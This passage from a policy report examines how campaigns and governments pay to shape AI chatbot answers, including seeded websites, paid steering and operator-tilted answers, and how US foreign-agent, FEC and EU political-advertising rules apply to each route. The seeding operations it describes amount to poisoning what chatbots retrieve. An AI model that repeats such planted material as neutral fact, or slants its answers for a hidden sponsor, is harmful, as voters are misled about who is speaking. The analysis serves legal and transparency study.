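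That citation shows that the material reaches answers, but Perplexity might have answered yes without it. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but provided no data. Wullman reports in a Hebrew article for Ynet (2026) that even officials concede the results so far are far from impressive.

### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act made public

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires anyone doing political work in the United States for a foreign government to register within ten days of becoming its agent, and before starting the work. The agent must file its contracts and any changes to them, and describe what it is doing. It must also file the material it distributes, which must carry a notice naming the agent and the foreign client. The public can read the filings online.

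The Act's definition of political activity is unusually broad. The Justice Department's form describes it as anything the agent intends or expects to influence any section of the American public on domestic or foreign policy. The definition doesn't depend on a candidate, an election date or an advertisement, so a blog post that almost nobody reads can qualify if the agent wrote it to influence people through a chatbot. Many election rules would be hard to apply to such a post.

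Most of what the Act requires reached the public in this case. Without the filed contract, outsiders would probably never have learned of the clause about "GPT framing results". Later filings let The Intercept name the subcontractors. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of Clock Tower X filings shows new material every few days through June and July, including ten batches on 2 June. All 11 websites also carry the notice. In the copies that Clock Tower X filed, it names the company as distributor and the State of Israel as its client.

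Perplexity's answer included no such notice. According to The Intercept, a ChatGPT or Claude user would have to ask the chatbot for its sources, click through to one of Parscale's sites and scroll to the bottom to see one. Most of these sites get only a few hundred human visitors a month, so the notice misses the people the contract was meant to influence.

A newer operation relies on the same arrangement. Piro, a New York media company, registered to work for Israel's government advertising agency, according to The Jerusalem Post, and runs a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), which draws on an investigation by The Guardian, describes 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words that the site published between 6 and 14 August. Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel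 is committing genocide in Gaza. The institute lists no address or researchers, and The Guardian found no sign that it legally exists. Calcalist reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute's articles.

*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) quotes Hanover's "about" page, where Hanover answers complaints about anonymity by pointing out that a notice on every page and the Justice Department's register both name the company responsible. That may well satisfy the law. But The Guardian also counted 20 reports that respond to accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has issued a final verdict. If a chatbot repeated this point, a fact-checker might not dispute it, but readers would not learn that a party to the dispute had paid to have it said 20 times.

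### Correcting wrong answers

People who do this work for campaigns mostly see it as publishing. Howell of Visigent argues that if candidates don't put out the right information, "who knows what the AI engines are going to grab onto". Run for Something Action says outright, "It's not advertising. It's not media." Chatbots do get election facts wrong. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May, the British think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers about the vote were inaccurate and that chatbots had invented candidates and financial scandals.

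Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) gives a more cheerful example. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, worked with a candidate for the board of Denver's regional transit district, an office that chatbots seemed to have no information about. The candidate arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the race would appear there. A sponsorship label seems unlikely to add anything in this case.

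Parscale defends much larger operations in the same way. He told the Washington Examiner that he was correcting false claims by Iran, that getting accurate information into AI systems was "ethical and critical", and that his filings had disclosed everything. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen replied that this was "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. Critics also doubt that accurate sources are the ones that benefit. Dewey Square Group, a Washington public-affairs firm, found in February that far-right sites and sites with very low factual integrity were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones.

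The argument from accuracy justifies publishing, but not obscuring who is speaking. Lloyd's answers were on Lloyd's own website, so a chatbot that cites the page shows voters that the answers are Lloyd's. An article that a campaign has paid a news site to run, or one on a site called Fact Signal, gets some of its credibility from seeming to come from somebody else. A true claim stays true when its sponsor is named, so if naming the sponsor makes the claim less persuasive, some of its persuasive effect came from hiding the name.

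Parscale's notices do name the client, though, and the chatbots leave them out, so the operator is the obvious place for a remedy. The notices under the Act use nearly identical wording, so retrieval software could search each page for it and print the client's name beside the link. The Act doesn't require this, because its duties fall on the foreign government's agent and the operator isn't one. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer, but a review for quality may miss a well-written page with a sponsor. The Justice Department has proposed changes to its rules under the Act, but the law firm Saul Ewing (2026) sees signs that amendments are unlikely in the near term.

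The landlords' association is American and doesn't work for anyone abroad, so the Act doesn't cover it. It can keep its contract with the content firm private, and nobody has to file copies of the articles. Whether the articles need any notice depends on election rules that legislators mostly wrote for candidates and recognisable ads.

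## The EU regulation on political advertising

If the rent-control vote took place in an EU country, a news site that accepted the association's money for an article against the measure would have to label the article as political advertising and name the association. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 covers referendums, including those in a single city, and applies even if there is no candidate and the article never tells anyone how to vote. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify, because the regulation's duties depend on who paid whom, and for what.

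### What counts as political advertising

The European Union defines political advertising as preparing, placing, promoting, publishing, delivering or disseminating certain messages "by any means". A message from a political actor, or on behalf of one, is covered unless it is purely private or purely commercial. Political actors include parties, candidates, elected officials, members of governments and organisations that exist solely to influence a vote. Any other message is covered if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations.

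The landlords' association exists for other reasons too, so its messages would count as political advertising only if they met the "liable and designed" test. If it set up a separate committee just to fight the measure, that committee would be a political actor, and nearly everything it published would count.

"Liable" roughly means that the message could have such an effect, and "designed" means that somebody intended it to. Regulators must consider the message's content, sponsor, language, context, means of distribution, audience and objective. They need a clear and substantial link between the message and the vote, and they can't infer intent from the message's actual effect alone.

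If a paid AI answer about rent control appeared weeks before a referendum on the subject, its sponsor, timing and objective would easily mark it as political advertising, but its content might not. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft that the Commission has since replaced, includes a checklist for judging whether a message is purely factual and neutral in tone. An answer with three accurate sentences on landlords and half a sentence on tenants could be judged to be both.

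The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full. The Czech version, *Pokyny na podporu provádění nařízení (EU) 2024/900* (2025), confirms that the regulation doesn't address whether a message is accurate. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

Payment matters more for which duties apply than for what counts as political advertising. The definition covers work that people normally do for pay, an organisation's in-house work, and linked ads under a campaign contract. But the labelling and record-keeping rules apply only to services, meaning work that one party does for another in return for something. Discounts, travel and free accommodation count as payment, while volunteers usually fall outside. An organisation that writes and posts its own messages is doing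 political advertising, but only the targeting rules apply to it.

The regulation exempts official information on how and when to vote, so the city could tell people when the polls open, which OpenAI's rules would not let it do in an ad. It also exempts government announcements that don't aim to sway a vote or a law, and free slots that the law reserves for candidates. Personal opinions and editorial content are exempt unless a third party pays for them.

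### What the public gets to see

The regulation divides the duties among three roles. The *sponsor* is the person or organisation on whose behalf others prepare or publish the ad. A *provider* does any of that work as a service, and a *publisher* is a provider that delivers the ad to the public.

Anyone selling advertising must ask each customer to declare whether an ad is political. The sponsor is responsible for answering truthfully. The seller doesn't have to investigate, and must challenge the answer only if the ad, the sponsor's identity or the context shows that it is plainly wrong.

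The publisher must attach a prominent label that identifies the ad as political, names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and states which vote or law the ad concerns. If a property fund controlled the landlords' association, the renter would see the fund's name too. This partly addresses the problem of "seductive names" in the Berkeley case.

The label must also disclose any targeting and lead to a longer *transparency notice*. The notice gives the dates, the amounts paid for the ad and for the whole campaign, and whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU. Where feasible, it also gives the number of views. Online notices must be machine-readable.

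According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the Commission launched a pilot of a public archive, the European Repository for online political advertisements, on 12 October 2026 and will announce separately when the first working version starts. Publishers do not have to use the repository until that version starts. Most will then have 72 hours to submit an ad, while the largest platforms and search engines must make theirs accessible immediately. Ads will stay available for seven years after they last ran, compared with one year under the DSA.

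The targeting rules are stricter than the labelling rules. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the person and got that person's explicit consent specifically for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, or target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. People who refuse consent must get an equivalent way to use the service without political ads.

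In the three months before a vote, the regulation also bars providers from selling political advertising services relating to that vote to sponsors from outside the EU, except permanent residents who are entitled to vote in it.

### Paid influencers

An influencer paid to argue against rent control may talk to her followers in her usual voice and produce nothing that looks like an advertisement, even though the payment has changed what she says. EU law has a clear rule for this case, which is very close to paid steering.

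Under the regulation, an opinion is not personal if a third party pays for it. The European Commission gives the example of people paid to post messages for or against a referendum result. If such a post meets the rest of the definition of political advertising, the influencer is its publisher and must provide the label and the notice. The consultation draft also described industry groups paying for creators to attend a Brussels event about a pending law in return for posts, and it treated the free trip as payment.

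The social media company usually has no duties in these cases, because it isn't paid specifically to carry the post. It becomes a publisher if someone pays it to boost the post. The Commission encourages platforms to give users tools for labelling their own political ads. In its response to the draft, Liberties, a European civil liberties group, welcomed the treatment of influencers as publishers but acknowledged that the Commission has no power to make those tools compulsory.

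Platforms could still have to act on a complaint. According to the draft, anyone can notify the influencer that a label is missing. If she doesn't add it without undue delay, the post becomes illegal content under the DSA, and the complainant can ask the platform to remove it. For political messages, this partly fills a gap in the DSA, which doesn't count creators' paid posts as ads.

A message can fall within the regulation's scope even if it is automated. The adopted guidelines suggest that coordinated posting through fake accounts or ready-made bots could be covered if it meets the definition of a political advertising service.

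### Promotion inside the answer

Recital 1 of the regulation comes closest to describing a paid AI answer. It lists forms that political advertising can take, including sponsored search results, "promotion in rankings" and "promotion of something or someone integrated into content, such as product placement". Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, to interpret the articles, but recitals can't create duties on their own.

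A *sponsored search result* is usually a separate link, so it resembles an adjacent ad. With *promotion in rankings*, the payment only changes the order of existing material. If the landlords paid an AI search service to rank their articles higher when it gathers pages for an answer, "promotion in rankings" would describe the deal almost exactly.

*Integrated promotion* has no border with the content around it. A film with a paid-for car in it contains no separate advertisement for the car, and neither does an answer that works the landlords' slogan into a paragraph contain a separate advertisement for the landlords. Product placement is a less good comparison for a change of emphasis, because it promotes an identifiable thing. An instruction to lead with housing supply promotes an argument, and a court would have to accept that an argument can be the "something".

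Influencers are a better comparison. A sponsor can leave the wording to an influencer, and the result is still a paid opinion. A chatbot's operator is in a weaker position than the influencer, because a chatbot has no personal opinions that the operator could claim it was expressing. It therefore shouldn't matter much that the model writes the sentences.

Under this reading of the regulation, the association is the sponsor of a steered answer, and the operator is both provider and publisher. The operator would have to label the answer, name the association, and keep a record for seven years of the service it provided and the amount it invoiced. That record would document the instruction to lead with supply.

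The regulation also deals better than the DSA with payments disguised as something else, such as a data licence. Under recital 53, if an artificial contract threatens to defeat the transparency rules, the duties apply to whoever in substance provides the advertising.

Three difficulties remain:

- **The message.** The definition covers only messages, and the guidelines exclude bare logos and party names for that reason. As under the DSA, an operator could argue that a mere preference about emphasis isn't a message. The finished answer clearly is one, though, and the association paid to shape it.
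- **The number of ads.** The consultation draft allowed one notice for the same ad on many billboards but required separate notices for ads with different content. Since a chatbot's wording varies, one notice for the whole instruction would be more sensible, but the repository is supposed to hold the ads themselves.
- **Consent.** The association only wants to reach people who can vote in the city. If the operator uses personal data such as location to select them, it is targeting and needs their explicit consent. Anyone who refuses must be able to use the service without political advertising, which here would mean getting the ordinary answer. A journalist could then compare the two versions and see the slant.

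### The other routes

The landlords' choice of route determines whether the renter sees their name.

| Route | Sponsor | Paid provider | Publisher | Label the renter would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ad | Association | Operator, any ad agency | Operator | Yes, on the ad |
| Paid steering | Association | Operator | Operator | Probably, on the answer |
| Source seeding | Association | Content firm | Content firm or paid website | Only on the original page |
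| Owner steering | Operator | None | None | No |
| Campaign chatbot, run in-house | Association | Any firm that writes its messages | None | No |
| Campaign chatbot, run by a contractor | Association | Contractor | Contractor | Yes |

The regulation easily applies to an ad next to an AI answer, if the operator accepts the ad. The "Vote no" box has fixed text, a buyer and a seller, and the guidelines list search engines among the media through which publishers can reach the public.

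The regulation exempts *ancillary* services such as printing, catering and website security, but only if they have no direct influence on the ad's content. In source seeding, the content firm doesn't qualify because it writes the articles and decides where to place them. If it pays a news site to run an article, the site is the publisher, but the firm is the publisher of anything it runs on its own website.

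The label must stay in place if others spread the ad further, but this duty falls on the article's publisher, who can't control what a chatbot does with the page. The chatbot's operator receives no payment for repeating the landlords' points, and according to the guidelines, very large search engines have duties under this regulation only when they provide political advertising services for payment. A paraphrase that blends the article with five other sources is also hard to describe as the same advertisement.

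Showing the sponsor's name beside the link would be easier under the EU regulation than with the American foreign-agent notices, because the regulation requires online notices to be machine-readable. It also calls for technical standards that help search engines index political ads, but it doesn't require chatbots to use the information.

The landlords could also avoid the label by having their own staff publish the articles on their own website. Because this is in-house work, they would not have to label the articles, no matter how many chatbots picked them up.

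The regulation may not cover a contract like Israel's with Clock Tower X. A foreign government is not a "political actor" under the regulation, and a general effort to improve a country's image may have no clear link to a particular vote or law. The American law on foreign agents does cover such work. But if the same firm worked on a European referendum, the EU rule would be stricter, because providers could not legally serve the foreign government in the three months before the vote, even with a label.

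An operator that deliberately tilts its answers to defeat rent control is carrying out political advertising in-house, so the transparency rules don't apply to this kind of owner steering. The targeting rules apply only if the operator uses personal data to decide who gets the tilted answers. It would need voters' consent to target only those in the city, but it would have no obligations under this regulation if it tilted the answers for everyone. Accidental bias from training falls outside the definition of political advertising because nobody designed it to influence the vote.

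Whether a campaign chatbot needs a label depends on who runs it. If the association operates "Rent Facts" itself, the guidelines exempt it from publishers' duties because nobody is providing publication as a service. A developer who wrote the bot's arguments would still have to keep records. If the association pays a contractor to run the bot and message voters, the contractor is a publisher and must label what it sends.

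The targeting rules could matter more here because they also cover in-house campaigns. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address a political ad only to a specific person or group. A bot that learns that a renter has two children and a lease ending in May, and uses those facts in its next argument, arguably does this with every message. The association would then need the renter's explicit consent and would have to explain how it used AI in the targeting. Its lawyers could reply that by targeting the legislators meant selecting an audience, and that this renter chose to start the conversation. The wording supports the broader reading, which includes tailored replies, but that would be a demanding rule for a website's chat window.

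### Does the regulation govern chatbots?

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) describe the regulation's rules on labels, sponsors and targeting, then state without argument that it "does not govern AI chatbots". Their paper reports an experiment on whether disclosure weakens a chatbot's persuasion, and they use the regulation as a model for rules that would tell people what a chatbot is trying to do.

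They are right that the regulation contains no rules written for chatbots. Its articles mention artificial intelligence only in connection with targeting and delivering ads. Their statement also largely holds for the situation they tested, a chatbot presenting one campaign's case. A campaign that ran such a bot itself would not have to label it, and even for a labelled bot, the regulation would not require disclosure of its instructions.

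The regulation has no special rules for chatbots, but it can still cover political advertising in them. It applies "irrespective of the means used" and defines a publisher as a provider that spreads political advertising "through any medium". It also covers political ads inside computer games, for which it has no special rules either. A "Vote no" box in ChatGPT is within its scope, and a paid slant in the answer very probably is too.

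The Commission has done little to clear this up. The introduction to its consultation draft repeated the list from recital 1 and added that political advertising can rely on AI. The adopted introduction omits both passages. This is weak evidence that the Commission changed its mind, because it rewrote the whole introduction, and recital 1 still stands. But the adopted introduction does not plainly state that a steered answer is a political ad.

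### Google and Meta leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took full effect. It said the definition of political advertising was so broad that it could not reliably identify every ad covered, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections across 27 countries. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in July 2025 that it would stop taking ads on politics, elections and social issues in the EU that October. It said the requirements were unworkable and cited legal uncertainty.

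The complaint about breadth has some merit. An ad about insulation subsidies could be political while parliament is debating a bill on them and ordinary marketing a year later. The complaint about election dates is weaker now that governments publish the dates on a Commission portal.

The regulation doesn't require either company to resume selling political ads. It forbids sellers to discriminate against sponsors solely because of where in the EU they are based, but according to the consultation draft, this creates no general duty to offer the service. The withdrawals reduce what the law can achieve, since a repository of political ads is less useful without the two companies that sold so many of them. They also leave campaigns with money to spend on influencers, websites and content for chatbots, where sponsors are harder to identify.

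The regulation still covers companies that refuse political ads. Under the guidelines, sellers that choose not to carry them must still ask customers to declare whether an ad is political. This applies to OpenAI, which sells ads across the EU and bans political ones. If the landlords declare "What rent control does to housing supply" to be an ordinary ad and OpenAI's reviewers don't notice that it is political, OpenAI will publish a political ad with no political label, and the renter will see it.

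### Enforcement before the vote

National authorities enforce most of the regulation. Governments had until 10 January 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties, which may reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a sponsor, the ceiling can instead be 6% of its annual income or budget. A landlords' association with an income of a million euros would risk a fine of at most 60,000 euros, not much more than it spent on the campaign, while the operator could be fined far more. Breaches in the last month before a vote count as particularly serious.

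The regulation also gives journalists, approved researchers, election observers, political actors and civil society groups an unusual right to ask a provider for its records on an ad, including who paid and how much. The provider normally has to answer free of charge, though it may give the amounts as totals or ranges. This is potentially the regulation's most useful rule for paid steering, because the contract can show that an AI answer was paid for even when the wording does not. But an operator that denies selling any such service can reply that it has no records, and it has up to a month to do so.

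If the referendum were in Portugal and the operator's European base in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally lead. The Portuguese authority would have to send it a reasoned account of the suspected breach. The Irish authority would then have up to a month to report its assessment, and the campaign could easily end before then.

Complaints to the publisher are handled faster. In the last month before a vote, large publishers must process them within 48 hours. But a complaint must identify the advertisement and explain what is wrong with it, and a renter who has read a paragraph about housing supply in an AI answer has no reason to think she has seen an advertisement.

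## US federal election disclaimers

Federal election law covers candidates for federal office and leaves ballot measures to the states, so it doesn't apply to the landlords' campaign against rent control. Suppose instead that rent control becomes an issue in a Senate race. One candidate promises a national cap on rent increases, the landlords' association wants to spend its $50,000 to defeat her, and a voter asks a chatbot what her housing plan would do.

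Federal disclaimer law now applies online, but an association that avoids telling people how to vote can leave its name off nearly everything it pays for there.

### Who must carry a disclaimer

The basic rule, section 30120 of title 52 of the US Code (reproduced in govinfo's *Voting and Elections*), requires a *political committee* to put a disclaimer on all its advertising to the general public, even ads that never mention voting. A political committee is a candidate's campaign, a party committee or a group such as a super PAC whose main purpose is to influence federal elections. Anyone else needs a disclaimer only on an ad that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, asks for political contributions, or is an *electioneering communication*, a category Congress created for certain television and radio ads.

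The FEC regulation *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, published online in the eCFR, requires a campaign that pays for its own ad to state that it paid. The landlords, acting independently of the candidate's opponent, would have to give their full name and a street address, phone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the message. Online, readers must be able to see a written notice without clicking on anything. If an ad is audio only, the notice must be in the audio, so a voice assistant would have to speak it.

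The FEC allows a shorter disclaimer when space limits built into the medium would make the full one fill more than 25% of the ad. The short version names the payer and leads to the full disclaimer in one click or tap. ChatGPT's ads already come close to this with a "Sponsored by" line and an "About this ad" option. An AI answer has no such space limit. The landlords' full disclaimer would be about 20 words, less than a tenth of the text if placed below a 200-word answer.

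### "Placed for a fee"

According to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), the agency has changed its position several times on which online messages count as advertising. In 1995 it decided that a political committee's website needed a disclaimer. In 2002 Congress introduced the term *public communication* for political advertising aimed at the general public. The FEC excluded the whole internet from the term, although committees' own websites and bulk emails still needed disclaimers. A federal court objected in 2004 that some internet messages clearly belonged in the definition. The FEC responded in 2006 by adding messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, and its explanation listed banners, pop-ups, streaming video and "directed search results".

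The FEC then struggled for years with disclaimers on small ads. Google asked in 2010 about search ads limited to 95 characters, and the FEC approved its proposal without deciding whether such ads qualified for an exception. When Facebook asked a similar question in 2011, the commissioners lacked the four votes needed to answer. The FEC began work on a new rule that year and adopted it in December 2022.

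The 2022 rule covers messages "placed for a fee" on someone else's website, device, app or advertising platform. According to the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022), the agency meant to regulate only messages that reach people through a medium someone else ordinarily owns or controls, such as a newspaper or television station. A chatbot that runs on a website or an app easily fits that description.

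Since March 2024 the definition has also covered messages *promoted* for a fee. The eCFR's *Public communication* defines promotion for a fee as a payment to a website or application to increase a message's "circulation, prominence, or availability" there. If the landlords paid an AI search service to rank their article higher among the pages it retrieves, the payment would fit that description.

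### Why online issue ads usually carry no name

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court worried that a vague rule about messages "relative to" a candidate would catch ordinary political discussion, so it confined the rule for independent spenders to express advocacy, such as "vote for", "defeat" and "reject". The FEC also counts a message as express advocacy if a reasonable person could only read it as urging a vote. "Her rent plan would mean fewer homes" meets neither test, because it criticises a policy and leaves the voter to draw the conclusion.

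Television advertisers so easily avoided the words that triggered regulation that Congress created a new category, electioneering communications, in 2002. It covers ads that mention a federal candidate, run within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, and can reach voters in that race. *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*, a note from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of an ad asking viewers to "contact your Congresswoman" about a pending bill. During those periods, the ad needs a disclaimer even though it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

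But the eCFR's *Electioneering communication* limits the definition to "any broadcast, cable, or satellite communication". The landlords have to name themselves if they put "Her rent plan would mean fewer homes" on local television in October, but not if they put the same sentence next to an AI answer on the same day.

The Constitution doesn't require this difference. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers for electioneering communications and refused to limit disclosure to express advocacy. The difference exists because Congress listed the media that mattered in 2002.

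The list is now out of date even for television. *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters* gives the example of two people watching the same show and the same political ad, one on ABC and the other on Hulu. The ABC viewer sees who paid for the ad, but the Hulu viewer might not. Campaign Legal Center, which published the piece and campaigns for stricter election rules, estimates that political advertising on streaming services exceeded 2.3 billion dollars in the 2024 election. In December 2025 it petitioned the FEC to name streaming in both definitions (Campaign Legal Center, 2025).

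### The five routes in a Senate race

Whether the voter sees a disclaimer depends as much on who is speaking as on the route.

| Route | Issue message, speaker not a committee | Express advocacy, speaker not a committee | Any message from a political committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paid steering | No | Probably | Probably |
| Source seeding, on a site paid to run the article | No | On the article only | On the article only |
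| Source seeding, on the speaker's own site | No | No | On the site only |
| Owner steering | No | No | Does not arise |
| Campaign chatbot, on the speaker's own site or app | No | No | Yes |

Paid steering fits the FEC's wording better than it fits the EU's Digital Services Act. The landlords pay a fee, the chatbot belongs to someone else, and the answer reaches the public. The landlords didn't write the answer, but the disclaimer duty applies to anyone who pays to place a message, "regardless of whether that person originally created, produced, or distributed" it. The FEC's 2006 treatment of paid search results also supports applying the duty here, because a search engine, like a chatbot, responds to what the user typed.

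The disclaimer rules are weak where they depend on what the answer contains. An instruction to lead with housing supply will produce paragraphs about housing supply, not "vote against her". An association that isn't a political committee can therefore buy a slanted answer just before a Senate election without a disclaimer, while a candidate's campaign would probably need one for the same slant.

A chatbot may also produce express advocacy by chance. If it has instructions to be critical of the candidate, it might end one answer in fifty with advice to vote for her opponent. Only that answer would need a disclaimer naming the landlords, and they wouldn't know which voter had received it. The operator could screen each answer for such phrases before displaying it, but the rule puts the duty on the payer, so the landlords would have to require the screening in their contract.

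Whether source seeding requires a disclaimer depends on where the money goes. If the landlords' content firm pays a news site to run an article urging the candidate's defeat, that is placement for a fee, and the article needs a disclaimer. If the landlords publish the article on their own site, it is not placement for a fee, even if chatbots repeat it. An article on the content firm's site is a less clear case. The landlords have paid and the site belongs to someone else, but they could describe the fee as the cost of writing, and the FEC stated in 2024 that its definition leaves out people whose only costs are for creating a message. The chatbot's operator is not paid in any of these cases, so the answer itself needs no disclaimer.

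An operator that tilts its own answers against a candidate is not making a public communication under the FEC's definition, because it pays nobody and uses its own application. Even an answer that ended "so vote against her" would need no disclaimer.

The disclaimer rules are clearest for campaign chatbots run by a committee. Since March 2024, committees have had to put disclaimers on their "internet applications" as well as their websites. A Senate campaign's housing chatbot must therefore name the campaign, but it need not disclose its instructions. The email rule is easier to avoid because it applies only when a committee sends more than 500 "substantially similar" emails, and a committee whose model writes a different argument to each voter might never send that many.

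### Could a chatbot company claim the media exemption?

Newspapers can endorse candidates without reporting the cost as a campaign expense, because federal law exempts news stories, commentaries and editorials from its definitions of contributions and expenditures. The exemption doesn't apply if a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. In 2006 the FEC extended the exemption to websites and "any internet or electronic publication", terms it meant to cover "a wide range of existing and developing technology".

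A chatbot company could reasonably argue that the press exemption covers its answers, since they deal with current events, are available to anyone who asks, and often summarise news reports. But courts ask whether the company is a press organisation and whether it was acting as one when it published the material. No editor reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and operators generally market their chatbots as assistants.

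Whether the press exemption covers slanted AI answers would also depend on how and when the slant was introduced. In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court refused the exemption to a special election edition of an anti-abortion group's newsletter, partly because the group hadn't used its normal staff to produce it or sent it to its normal readers. An operator whose answers lean the same way all year would have a stronger claim to the exemption than one that added an instruction about a single Senate candidate in October.

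The operator wouldn't need the exemption to avoid a disclaimer, because the disclaimer rule doesn't cover an operator slanting its own AI's answers. It might need the exemption to avoid reporting, because anyone who spends more than $250 a year on independent express advocacy must report it. But it is hard to show that adding a line to a system prompt costs more than $250, so the operator may rarely need the exemption for reporting either.

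Working with the candidate's opponent looks riskier, because corporations can't contribute to federal candidates. But *FEC OKs Members of Congress Appearing in Online Commercial Content*, another Wiley note, describes an FEC opinion allowing members of Congress to take part in content for Pray.com. The rule on coordinating with candidates covers only public communications, and content on a company's own platform isn't one. An operator could cite that opinion to defend a tilt in its AI's answers that it had discussed with a campaign.

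None of this would protect the landlords. A newspaper's exemption doesn't cover the people who buy ads in it, and the same should be true of a chatbot.

### Paid influencers and the person who asks

The 2024 rule does not mention chatbots, but the FEC's reasons for exempting influencers are the best defence for an operator that sells slanted answers.

Under the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), a social media video is a public communication and needs a disclaimer if a committee pays the platform to boost it. The video doesn't need a disclaimer if the committee pays a person to make it and post it to that person's followers. The FEC reasoned that the followers "have sought out such communications".

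An operator would have only a weak argument that paid chatbot answers about a Senate candidate are exempt, like influencers' posts, because users seek them out. The exemption is for individuals, the operator owns the medium, and people also seek out search results. A user who asks about the candidate wants information, and hasn't sought out the version that landlords paid for.

 The user wanted information about the candidate, and didn't seek out the landlords' version of it.

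Commissioners disagreed about the exemption. Republican Commissioner Sean Cooksey called it "a win for free speech on the internet" in Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023), while Democratic commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard thought the FEC had "missed a golden opportunity".

Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to require these disclaimers. Its best-known example is a 2022 video in which the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi teased Mehmet Oz, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, about having moved from New Jersey. The video didn't disclose that John Fetterman's campaign had paid her to make it.

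The petition also disputes the FEC's 2006 justification that the public could find payments to bloggers in campaigns' spending reports. Campaigns now usually pay agencies instead. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying Village Marketing Agency nearly $4 million for "digital consulting", and nobody can connect that sum to a particular post.

The FEC has done even less about AI. In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule on deceptive AI-made campaign ads. The FEC declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. The ban could cover a faked recording of an opponent, but it wouldn't help the voter in the Senate race, because a slanted answer impersonates nobody.

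### The Honest Ads Act

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017, after Russian operatives had bought Facebook ads during the 2016 election. It would have added paid internet and digital messages to the definition of electioneering communications. Under the bill, the landlords' slanted answer would have needed a disclaimer if it mentioned the candidate in the last 60 days of the Senate race, even without a call to vote.

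The bill would also have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors to keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 a year on political ads. The file would have covered native advertising and sponsorships, and ads about national legislative issues as well as candidates. An operator of ChatGPT's size that sold political slants would probably have had to include them. The bill would not have covered owner steering or articles on the landlords' own site, because neither involves paying a platform.

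Congress never enacted it. The House passed its main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much larger elections bill, but the Senate passed neither version. Later proposals focused on AI. In 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved a bill requiring political ads to disclose substantial use of AI-generated material, but the full Senate didn't vote on it. That disclosure would have told voters how an ad was made, which is of little use for chatbot answers because all of them are AI-generated. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, published in December 2026, the reform group Issue One was still urging Congress to put digital ads under the same rules as television ads.

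### A regulator without enough votes

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes for most major decisions, including opening an investigation, issuing an advisory opinion or writing a rule. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub. A third Republican left five months later. That left two Democrats, Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, in charge of the agency through the 2026 midterms, when consultants were selling campaigns influence over chatbot answers. Broussard wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that six commissioners would be best but four would be acceptable.

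Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026). The Senate Rules Committee didn't advance them until 1 December, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). As of 7 December, the full Senate was due to vote that evening and seemed likely to confirm them.

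*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the new commissioners would inherit a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The FEC estimates that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year. Its staff have kept publishing campaign finance reports, so a journalist can still look up which committees paid which consultants.

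With exactly four members, two from each party, the FEC would need a unanimous vote to tell the landlords whether a slanted AI answer must carry a disclaimer naming them.

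## US state laws on paid posts, platform records and bots

State law would govern the landlords' original plan, a $50,000 campaign against a city's rent-control measure. In California and Texas, people whom campaigns pay to post online must disclose the payment. Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to open their records to the public. California also has a law against bots that pose as people to influence a vote, and a lesser-known rule about altered search results.

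None of these laws would reliably put the landlords' name next to a slanted answer, though Washington's would do the most to expose the deal behind the answer.

| Route | Paid-post notice (California) | Seller's public records (Washington) | Report on altered search results (California) | Bot notice (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ad | No, the ordinary ad disclaimer applies | Yes | No | No |
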